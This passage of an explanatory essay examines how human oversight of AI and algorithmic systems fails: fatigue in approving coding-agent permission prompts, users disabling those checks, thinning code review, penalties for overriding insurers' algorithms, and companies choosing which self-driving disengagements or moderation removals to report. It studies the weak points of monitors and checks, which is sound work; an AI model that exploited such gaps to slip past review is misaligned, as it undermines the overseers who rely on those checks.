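The last three people in the table would all report an approval rate of 97%, although one stops every dangerous action and another stops only three in 100. The most careful person has a higher approval rate than the one who answers at random.

Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% earlier in 2026. If the company measured it the same way both times, the rise could mean that the agent proposed fewer bad actions, that users grew more tired, or that different people were using the product. The switch to auto mode makes later figures even harder to compare, because the software now handles most of the harmless requests that people used to approve. An organization's approval rate could fall sharply after the switch even if nobody read the requests more closely.

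Users reject plans much more often, refusing 39% of those that Claude presents. A plan is written in ordinary language, appears once, and concerns something the user cares about, so the higher rate suggests that people do read requests that are worth reading. It doesn't show that they catch dangers at that stage, since they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) and much less often because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

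The settings that users choose are better evidence that prompts have stopped working as a check. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some of these users may be working in sealed-off test environments where little can go wrong. Still, the approval rate counts only the prompts that people left on, so it omits the actions that nobody reviewed.

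### When asking about everything is less safe

If reviewers' attention runs out, an organization might protect itself better by asking them to review fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to examine this. Software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a cutoff go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer. A dangerous action can get through if it scores below the cutoff or if the reviewer approves it.

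Fatigue enters through the reviewer's reliability, *r*, which is the chance of catching a dangerous action. It depends on *n*, the reviewer's running count of requests:

*r*(*n*) = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)

The reviewer catches every dangerous request up to a capacity of *C* requests. Each request after that lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 50% at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onward.

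Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a day, four of them dangerous, and the reviewer can check 25 actions. The software ranks the actions by risk fairly well but not perfectly.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Average reliability | Dangers stopped | Dangers let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The riskiest 10 | 2 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The riskiest 40 | 3 | 94% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
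| All 200 | 4 | 38% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Increasing the number of requests from 40 to 200 shows the reviewer one more dangerous action but cuts the reviewer's average reliability by more than half. An organization that asks for approval of every action can claim the most human oversight of the three, even though it lets through the largest number of dangerous actions.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions chosen to be difficult, and he had labeled two-thirds of them as dangerous or needing approval. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones. Doubling the capacity to 50 reduced that 57% to 39%, so a second reviewer or a proper break could help as much as a better cutoff.

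Asking reviewers to approve fewer actions helps only if the software can rank actions by risk. If it chose actions at random, asking about every action would always stop the most dangerous actions overall, because each extra request would still give the reviewer at least a 20% chance of catching any danger in it. An organization that cuts requests without testing how well its software ranks risks may simply be reducing oversight.

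Turan acknowledges that his result follows from an assumption about fatigue and that he did not study real reviewers. The assumption is generous in that a fresh reviewer catches everything, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only 17% at first. Their rate later fell to less than a third of that, proportionally almost as large a drop as in Turan's model. But reviewers who start at such a low rate miss most of the dangers that reach them, even with the best cutoff.

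Yan's small experiment on real people doesn't support the idea, because asking less did not make participants more discerning. Those who answered all 18 prompts approved 40% of the overreaching actions. Others had software that automatically approved eight harmless actions and asked about the remaining ten, including all seven that overreached, and they approved 46% of the overreaching actions. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and people who know that software has already screened the requests may relax, an effect that Turan's model leaves out.

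### Twice the output, a steady revert rate

Code review seems to be the stage where a tired or hurried reader is most likely to let AI mistakes into a product, and one company's records provide a good test of this. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study found that output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3.

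The developers don't appear to have split their work into smaller pieces, though a target like this encourages people to do so. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Output hardly changed when the order came, but it rose when each developer began using AI. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

Code quality held up, as far as the firm's records could show. When a change causes trouble, developers can revert it by undoing it with another pull request. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly across the company. Each developer's number of reverts rose with AI use, but more slowly than their number of pull requests (1.4-fold against 1.8-fold). Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This evidence deserves serious attention from anyone who expected large amounts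 of AI code to break the product within months, because it comes from a long record of real work and the company did not take part in the analysis.

Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. A reviewer may approve a change silently after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, so these figures show less visible scrutiny but don't measure how much attention people paid. The AI-written changes that people reviewed received slightly more comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to get through review.

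Whether the steady revert rate means that the missing human review was unnecessary depends on how people discover the mistakes they revert. If a change crashes the product, alarms and customer complaints will expose it whether or not anyone read the code. For failures of that kind, a steady revert rate is good evidence that nothing got worse, and the automated reviewers may be part of the reason.

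Other flaws stay hidden until somebody reads the code, such as a security hole nobody has used yet or a calculation that is slightly wrong. Like a takeover count, the revert rate includes only the problems people notice and act on. Suppose 6 of 100 changes have such a flaw, and developers find and revert half of them. The revert rate is 3%, and 3 flawed changes remain. Suppose output then doubles to 200 changes, 9% of them have such a flaw, and developers find and revert only a third because they read less of the code. The revert rate is still 3%, but 12 flawed changes remain.

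The firm's data don't show that this happened. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and they conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. Developers may have been clearing old faults or repairing new ones, and the researchers had no records to show which. Engineers could find out by rereading a random sample of changes from before and after the order, spending the same time on each.

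Many reviewers outside this firm are under pressure too. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% of 239 survey respondents said that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review.

AI companies face the same problem when they build AI. Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of its research and development work, meaning that the AI did most of a task while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. They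 propose that independent auditors pick pieces of finished work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If nobody on the team could, development of that piece would stop until someone could.

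## Reviewers penalized for disagreeing with the machine

In insurance companies and government departments, a reviewer who doubts a machine's recommendation may have to write an explanation, get a supervisor's signature, miss a target or risk dismissal, whereas someone who doubts a coding agent's request can refuse it with one click. A tight time limit also discourages overrides, because a reviewer can agree without opening the file but has to read it to find grounds for disagreeing.

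### How a penalty raises agreement

Suppose a reviewer values correcting a wrong recommendation as much as they regret spoiling a right one, and call that amount 1. If they think the chance that the machine is wrong is *q*, an override is worth *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, to them. If each override also costs them *k* in effort or risk, they will override only when:

*q* > (1 + *k*)/2

When there is no penalty for overriding the machine, the reviewer does so whenever it seems more likely wrong than right. With a penalty of 0.6, they have to be more than 80% sure the machine is wrong, and with a penalty of 1 they never override it.

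Suppose this reviewer sees 1,000 cases, 90 of which the machine gets wrong. In 900 cases nothing looks wrong to the reviewer, though 18 of them contain errors. In another 60 the reviewer puts the chance of an error at 60%, and in the remaining 40 at 90%. Both estimates are correct, so each of these two groups contains 36 errors.

| Cost of an override | Overrides | Agreement with the machine | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Wrong final decisions |
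|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90% | 72 | 28 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 96% | 36 | 4 | 58 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The machine is 91% accurate throughout, but as the reviewer's agreement with it rises to 100%, wrong final decisions almost double. In the middle row, 90% of overrides are right, up from 72%, which could mislead a manager who audits only overrides. That audit would miss the 36 errors that the reviewer suspected and let through.

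Reviewers' agreement with a machine is evidence of its accuracy only if they would have agreed less often with a worse one. The reviewer in the last row would agree just as often with a machine that was wrong half the time.

### naviHealth's 1% target

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, helps insurers manage the care that patients receive after leaving the hospital. Many of these patients have Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US government's insurance for older and disabled people. An algorithm called nH Predict estimates how long each patient will need to stay in a nursing home. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, described a patient named Walter, whose predicted stay was 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that prediction when asserting that she had recovered enough to lose coverage, and two days later her insurer issued a payment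 denial.

Some employees objected to how closely the company followed the predictions. In internal communications from 2021 obtained by STAT (2023), they complained that people higher up were rejecting their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Several cases involved patients who still needed daily infusions to treat infections.

STAT's summary of the investigation, *Denied by AI*, reports that the company set an overall 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees risked being fired if they did not comply. *Outrage of the Month*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, notes that the target applied whether or not Medicare's coverage rules justified more days.

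On a prediction of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. An overall target lets short stays offset long ones, but the margin is still small. A care manager with 20 such patients would have 332 predicted days and about three days to spare among all of them. One patient who needed an extra week of infusions would take more than twice that.

A target like this can also make the algorithm look accurate. Suppose it predicts 17 days for each of 100 patients, of whom 70 need 17 days and 30 need 24. Its predictions are 2.1 days too short on average. If staff end everyone's coverage on day 17 and the patients go home, the recorded stays match the predictions. Engineers who retrained the algorithm on those records would be using data that wrongly show all 100 patients needing 17 days.

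In *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, NaviHealth told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only" to help with discharge planning, and that it does not use the algorithm to make coverage decisions. That may be true in the narrow sense that a person made each decision, but this made little difference to the patient if that person could lose their job for departing from the estimate.

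The company had a legitimate interest in limiting unnecessary nursing home stays, which are expensive. The reporting shows pressure on staff and an effort to control costs. It doesn't show that naviHealth published the resulting agreement as a safety figure or set the target to mislead anyone about the algorithm.

Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, though they may still consult an algorithm. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, and in February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of their claims but let the contract claims proceed. A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The 2023 target can't have caused that rise because it came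 later.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Lack of time made it hard for doctors at the insurer Cigna to disagree with the machine. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in 2023 for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica that a system called PXDX let the company's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

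All those denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, they would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of roughly 60 full-time doctors over the same two months. Four minutes was Cigna's target for a different kind of review, prior authorization, in which a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment. A later ProPublica article, reposted by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes internal dashboards from early 2022 that show the target. Debby Day, who worked at Cigna as a medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that they couldn't do the cases in four minutes, "Not if you want to do a good job."

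Cigna called the 2023 reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, according to ProPublica. It said the system could automatically approve claims with the correct diagnosis codes. A former official who helped conceive the program said they had thought it might fall into a legal gray zone, but the company's lawyers approved it.

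For some claims, 1.2 seconds may be enough, such as when a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one. A doctor who reads the whole file may reach the same answer, but the coverage rule has made the decision, and the doctor's signature adds no evidence that it was right. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons, and regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records.

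Appeals are a poor measure of how many denials were wrong. PBS cites federal data showing that US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Even if every appeal had succeeded, insurers could have said that 99.8% of their denials stood. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth are mistaken to infer a 90% error rate from the share of appealed denials that were reversed, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

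Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California. The Hospitalist reports that they accuse it of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed. According to a ProPublica follow-up, a congressional committee asked Cigna for its legal memos on the system and the number of denials by each doctor, and two organizations that accredit health insurers opened investigations. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician, rather than software alone, to decide that care is not medically necessary. Cigna's process already included a doctor, so such a requirement changes little unless somebody also checks what the doctor does.

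### The Home Office's written reasons

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what immigration officials should do next. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about the tool. In *Automating the hostile environment* (2024), it reported that officials had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they had more time to reverse a rejection than an acceptance.

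A written reason may take only a minute or two, but an official who handles 60 recommendations a day and doubts ten of them could spend up to 20 minutes a day writing explanations. Privacy International suggests that officials with targets and backlogs may accept recommendations to save themselves work. The documents show the difference in paperwork, but the group gives no acceptance rates from before and after the requirement, so the requirement's effect on decisions is an inference.

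The Home Office's defense appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator on a request for documents about the tool. The department said that it encouraged staff to reject inappropriate recommendations, set no targets for acceptances or rejections, and had a person review every recommendation before any decision that would affect a migrant. Staff also had to enter an accepted action into another system before it took effect. This weakens the criticism somewhat, because accepting a recommendation also takes extra work, though officials don't have to explain why the action is right.

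The department also said it checked all its data and rules every year using random samples. These checks could find a faulty rule, but they might not show whether officials were accepting recommendations they doubted.

The Home Office and Privacy International disagree about how much the tool decides. The Home Office said that the tool only prioritizes cases and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International points to training materials that mention recommendations about bail conditions and deportations. The regulator accepted the Home Office's account and let it withhold the remaining details, but the regulator was ruling on freedom of information and did not examine how carefully officials review recommendations.

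Privacy International raised that question in a data protection complaint to the same regulator on August 18, 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may in effect be fully automated. Computer Weekly reported that the regulator could bar the Home Office from using the tools unlawfully. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC in October 2026 among the AI tools the immigration system was testing or using.

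### Experiments that change the cost

Experiments have more often varied what reviewers are held accountable for, or how easily they can agree, than how much paperwork an override requires. In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people used an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. This suggests that employers will get better overrides if they hold staff accountable for correct decisions rather than for agreeing with the machine.

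Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask to see it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw a recommendation with an explanation, but they liked these designs less. An organization that wants reviewers to think before overriding a system could use similar steps when they agree with it.

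Requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides does not always stop staff from catching errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a software fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The study could not show how many more errors staff would have caught without that requirement.

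### Human review as cover for a flawed tool

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to review the output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. He cites evidence that people are generally unable to do what the policies require, such as recognizing when an algorithm is wrong. In his account, the requirement still reassures the public and reduces scrutiny of the algorithm. Agencies can then adopt tools they could not otherwise have justified and avoid accountability for the harm, because a person officially made the decision.

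Penalties for overriding an algorithm strengthen Green's argument. He is mostly concerned with people who try to oversee an algorithm and fail, but a care manager who spots an error and stays silent to keep their job could have corrected it. The employer still has the reassurance that a person made the decision, and the person who signed may be blamed for it.

Green's argument depends on oversight being ineffective. He accepts that human review might be a reasonable compromise if it worked, and the Allegheny staff seem to have provided some protection. His remedy allows for this by requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review both before the agency went ahead.

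### When overrides make decisions worse

Organizations have good reasons to discourage some overrides. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The more often managers overruled the test's recommendations, the sooner their hires tended to leave. In a study of bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so penalizing every judge equally for overrides would have discouraged the most useful ones too.

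An override's value can also depend on the type of case. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule the software that chose which products to stock. Overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6% on average but improved it for products whose sales were still growing, where the software had less history to learn from. A retailer with those results could require approval for overrides on established products and let merchants override the software freely on new ones.

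Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example is overconfident. In the 60 cases where they put the chance of an error at 60%, the true chance is 30%. Everything else stays the same.

| Cost of an override | Agreement with the machine | Wrong decisions, sound reviewer | Wrong decisions, overconfident reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 46 | 64 |
| 0.6 | 96% | 58 | 40 |
| 1 or more | 100% | 90 | 72 |

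A moderate penalty for overriding the machine improves the overconfident reviewer's results and worsens the sound reviewer's, even though the two agree with the machine equally often in every row of the table. Both reviewers do worst when they cannot override it at all.

To find out which kind of reviewer it has, an organization could waive the override paperwork for a random half of cases and have experts do a blind review of a sample from each half. In the example, waiving the paperwork produces 60 more overrides per 1,000 cases. If 36 of them are right, the paperwork was mostly blocking good decisions, and if only 18 are right, it was mostly preventing bad ones.

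The share of those extra overrides that must be right depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as with a safety driver's threshold. If sending a patient home too early does four times as much harm as paying for a few unnecessary days, the extra overrides are worthwhile when more than one in five is right, and even the overconfident reviewer should be free to make them.

The experts could not use the recorded length of stay of naviHealth's patients as the correct answer, because the target helped determine it. They would need to assess whether patients were ready to leave and track what happened to them afterwards, including how many returned to the hospital.

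## Deciding which interventions and errors are published

A monitor's objection affects a published figure only if someone decides that it counts. After a test drive, an engineer may decide by reading the car's log and asking whether the safety driver needed to take over. A social media platform can decide in advance through its definition of a statistic, so that removing one post raises the figure and removing another lowers it.

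Companies have to decide which interventions and errors to publish. A safety driver who switches off the automation to park the car at the end of the day has not found a fault in it, and a count that included those moments would be of little use. But the people who decide what to include often work for the company whose figure depends on it, and outsiders rarely see what they left out.

### California's old rule

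California created its disengagement reports in 2014, according to the *Initial Statement of Reasons*, a 2025 document from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Once a year, companies with a testing permit listed their disengagements, described the causes, and gave the number of miles each car had driven itself.

As of September 2024, the California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, required companies to report only some switches out of self-driving mode in cars with a safety driver. They had to report deactivations after a failure in the technology was detected and takeovers that "the safe operation of the vehicle requires".

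The rule used the word "requires" without giving a test for telling a necessary takeover from one that interrupted a car about to correct itself, so each company had to devise its own.

As a result, their reports were hard to compare. *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*, a commentary on one year's filings, noted that Delphi and Nissan gave detailed causes while others gave less detail. Apple changed its method partway through a year. It first reported every type of disengagement, including ordinary software warnings, then only significant ones. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* pointed out that Apple's numbers became much better after the switch.

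Companies still presented the results as a measure of progress. Waymo's *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017) reported that its rate of "safety-related" disengagements had fallen from 0.8 per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016. It counted 124 reportable disengagements in 635,868 miles, or about one every 5,100 miles. The software may well have improved that much, but readers could not check without knowing how many takeovers Waymo had judged not reportable each year and whether it had judged them the same way in both years.

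### Replaying a takeover in simulation

A company can try to determine whether a takeover was necessary by simulating what would have happened without it. Google, where Waymo began, said it tested every disengagement this way. In a typical replay, engineers start from the car's log at the moment of the takeover and let the software keep driving. The simulator moves the other road users according to assumptions about how they would have behaved, and the engineers check whether the car hits anything or how close it comes.

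Koopman, who criticized the incentives behind disengagement counts, gave the hypothetical example of a company that reports a takeover only if simulation shows the car would have hit something without it. Suppose one of the company's drivers takes over near a pedestrian. Koopman accepts that the takeover probably shouldn't count if the car would have missed the pedestrian by 10 or 20 feet. He thinks it should count if the car would have missed by one inch, but the company's rule excludes both cases.

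The cutoff for which takeovers count can affect the published rate more than the quality of the car does. Suppose drivers take over 180 times in 100,000 miles. When each case is simulated without the takeover, the car hits something in six of them and passes within three feet of something in another 24.

| What the company counts | Reported takeovers | Miles per reported takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Every takeover | 180 | 556 |
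| Simulated collisions and gaps under three feet | 30 | 3,333 |
| Simulated collisions only | 6 | 16,667 |

A predicted miss of one inch is also weak evidence that the real car would have missed the pedestrian. If the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one foot, the car would have hit the pedestrian about 47% of the time. At a predicted gap of ten feet, the chance is practically zero. A company using simulation fairly would therefore count near misses, with a margin at least as wide as the simulator's usual error.

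Simulation has an advantage over a raw count because it can filter out needless takeovers, so a company doesn't look worse than its rivals just because its drivers act early. But the company builds the simulator and grades itself with it. If the replay relies on what the car's sensors detected, a pedestrian the car failed to see may also be missing from the simulation, which would then wrongly show that the driver had no reason to take over.

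### The DMV changes its mind

In April 2025, the DMV proposed to close this gap by making companies report all disengagements every month, including any takeover the driver thought appropriate. The only exceptions were disengagements expected in a planned test or at the edge of the area where the car was designed to drive. Companies would have had to report a takeover even if they later concluded from simulations that it had been unnecessary. The DMV wanted to use the data to track incidents and evaluate companies' applications for further testing and deployment.

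The public could comment until June 9. By December, the California DMV had decided to drop disengagement reports, and its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* supported a narrower report on system failures instead. The state approved the final rules on April 28, 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced "new safety metrics" without mentioning that disengagement reports had been dropped.

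The industry played a large part in the reversal. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes companies as "collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting". They called the reports burdensome and argued that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons, especially with a safety driver on board, and are less related to safety than other measures. The DMV accepted these comments and concluded that disengagements were no longer the most meaningful measure of how safely a system performs.

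The DMV gave way to companies on other points too. When it removed a requirement for indicators that emergency crews could read from outside a car, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected that the DMV had "accepted industry arguments". Koopman, as well as companies, had argued against disengagement counts. He urged California to stop requiring them because they rewarded unsafe testing. He wanted measures of how safely companies conduct their road tests, which would include how well their drivers supervise the cars. The new failure reports do not include such measures.

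The public also lost a source of information about self-driving cars. When California revised its rules in 2018, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog told Automotive Testing Technology International that these reports, along with those on crashes, let people see how well the cars were working. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also used them to develop a first classification of what causes disengagements. The reports were a poor way to rank companies, but their descriptions of what went wrong could still be useful.

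### What counts as a system failure

Under the new rule, a company testing with a safety driver must report each time the driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". California DMV's *Express Terms* defines this as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This includes cases where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited".

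To justify the change, the DMV said the old rule had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The old rule actually covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required, so it excluded a driver's purely precautionary takeover. The DMV's description better fits its own April 2025 draft. It may also reflect what some companies submitted, since Apple reported every type of disengagement for half a year.

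The difference makes it harder to see what the new rule leaves out. Suppose a car with every sensor working misjudges a gap and pulls out in front of a cyclist, and the driver brakes. The old wording required the company to report the takeover because it was necessary for safe operation, but the new wording requires a report only if the misjudgment was a malfunction. A company could argue that software that ran as designed did not malfunction, even if its decision was bad. The DMV probably expects a broader reading, since its list of causes includes software issues and the actions of other road users, but the text is ambiguous.

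The new rule keeps one safeguard from the abandoned draft. Companies must report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict the likely outcome. In Koopman's example, a company could no longer leave out a failure on the grounds that the car would have missed the pedestrian by an inch. But it could still conclude that passing so close was not a failure.

The company first decides which interventions and errors to report. The DMV can ask for more information about a reported failure, including up to 30 seconds of sensor records from before it happened. It can also ask about incidents it learns of from the police, the public or the press. But it receives no list of the takeovers that a company classified as precautionary, so it has little chance of spotting a doubtful classification that nobody else noticed.

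### Whether drivers face less pressure

Safety drivers should face less pressure to avoid precautionary takeovers, because the company no longer has reason to fear that these will hurt its public record. In the earlier signal-detection example, the driver made fewer needless takeovers after a talk with a supervisor, but also caught fewer real failures. The table assumes 100,000 miles and a company that classifies every takeover correctly.

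| | All takeovers | Miles per takeover | Takeovers for real failures | Miles per reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the talk | 280 | 357 | 180 | 556 |
| After the talk | 130 | 769 | 120 | 833 |

If the company has to publish every takeover, the talk more than doubles its figure, compared with a 50% improvement if it publishes only failures. The new rule therefore reduces the reward for holding back but does not remove it, because a failure is counted only when a driver responds to it.

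The company could get the same 833 miles per failure without changing how its drivers behave, by classifying 60 of their 180 justified takeovers as precautionary. The statistic would be just as misleading, but everyone on the road would be much safer. If a reporting rule has to leave room for discretion, it does less harm when engineers use it to classify takeovers than when drivers use it to decide whether to take over, and investigators can still check the logs.

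A company that wants to start or expand testing without a driver must submit its system failures from the previous year, so its permission to operate may now depend partly on a number it helps to define.

### Stalled cars and hard braking

The DMV added two other reports that depend less on a safety driver's judgment. One covers immobilizations, when a driverless car stops and cannot continue without manual intervention. The DMV had received reports of cars stopped in the road as driverless testing grew in 2021 and 2022. Federal regulators opened an investigation into Cruise's vehicles in December 2022. Companies must now report where the car stopped, for how long, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks.

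Remote assistants, who advise a car without driving it, can still affect this count. The DMV explained in 2025 that they resolve many stops, and that it was interested in the ones where somebody had to retrieve the car. A company that hires more or better assistants could therefore report fewer immobilizations with the same software, which would be good for traffic but would not mean that its cars got stuck less often.

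The other report covers hard braking by the automated system. A company must report an event when the car slows by at least 3 meters per second, or about 7 mph, while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. The car's instruments can measure all of this, so nobody has to decide whether the braking was necessary. The report also includes the type of object that triggered the braking, or records that the system recognized no object, which could help identify cars that brake when nothing is in the way.

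Hard braking is useful to track alongside the failure count because a driver who waits longer before taking over does so less often, but gives the car more time to brake hard by itself. If a company's reported failures fell while its hard braking rose on the same roads, the DMV would have a reason to ask how the company instructs its drivers.

The measure has gaps, however. After companies complained that it would capture harmless maneuvers, the DMV limited it to roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, reasoning that unexpected braking is more dangerous there. This excludes many slower streets where cars encounter pedestrians. A company can also reduce hard braking by making the car respond less. Months before the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers switched off hard emergency braking, which would have improved a figure like this one.

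Companies have 120 days from the date the regulations take effect before these reporting duties begin, which means late August 2026 at the earliest.

### Tesla's robotaxis

California's rules apply only to vehicles designed to drive themselves without constant human supervision. In 2025, Tesla began offering rides in the San Francisco Bay Area with a human driver who supervised its driver-assistance software. A driver in one of these cars could take over many times a day without creating a reportable disengagement. Under the new rules, the DMV may use demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage to decide whether a vehicle is autonomous, rather than rely only on the company's label.

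Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, started in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. Texas did not require a count of interventions, and Tesla did not publish one in the service's first months. The company had to report crashes to federal regulators, but it asked them to withhold its descriptions of what happened. Outsiders could therefore count crashes but not the times an employee prevented one.

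### Facebook's proactive rate

Social media platforms face a similar choice about which of their moderators' actions to count. Facebook for years promoted its proactive rate, the share of removed posts that its software found before any user reported them:

proactive rate = removals found first by software ÷ all removals

Facebook (2021) reported that this rate for hate speech had risen from 24% in late 2017 to 80.5% in late 2019 and 97% in late 2020. It presented the rise as evidence of rapid progress in AI. But the denominator contains only posts that Facebook removed, so the rate doesn't measure how much hate speech stayed up. The rate also falls whenever moderators remove more posts in response to users' complaints.

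Suppose users publish 100,000 posts in a month that break the rules on hate speech.

| What changes | Found by software and removed | Removed after a complaint | Proactive rate | Left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 95,000 |
| Software finds ten times as many | 40,000 | 1,000 | 97.6% | 59,000 |
| Moderators remove a tenth as many | 4,000 | 100 | 97.6% | 95,900 |

The figure improves by the same amount whether the platform makes its software much better or almost entirely ignores its users' complaints. In the last row, the software is as good as before, and more hate speech stays up.

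An October 2021 Wall Street Journal article, excerpted on Slashdot, described internal documents showing that, two years earlier, Facebook had cut the time human reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints. Facebook had also made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. According to the Journal, this made the company more dependent on AI and inflated the technology's apparent success. Gizmodo and ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* both relied on the Journal for the same account, so they do not confirm it independently.

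The documents also included employees' estimates that Facebook removed only a low-single-digit percentage of the posts that broke its rules. This is compatible with a proactive rate of 97%, as the last row of the table shows, because the two percentages have different denominators. They are easy to confuse, and Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* said that AI now removed more than 97% of content deemed hateful or dangerous, a much stronger claim than the proactive rate supports.

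It is unclear how much the cut raised the published rate. At 80.5%, software found about four removed posts for every one that came from a complaint, and at 97% it found about 32. Complaint removals would have had to fall by 87% to explain that change alone. Better or more widely used software probably accounts for a good part of the increase. Most of the earlier rise, from 24%, may have come before the cut.

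Facebook also had a financial reason to reduce human review. ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%* repeats the Journal's figure that reviewers cost the company $2 million a week in 2019. The Journal's account is evidence that the decision affected both the monitors and the statistic, but a wish to save money explains it without any plan to mislead the public.

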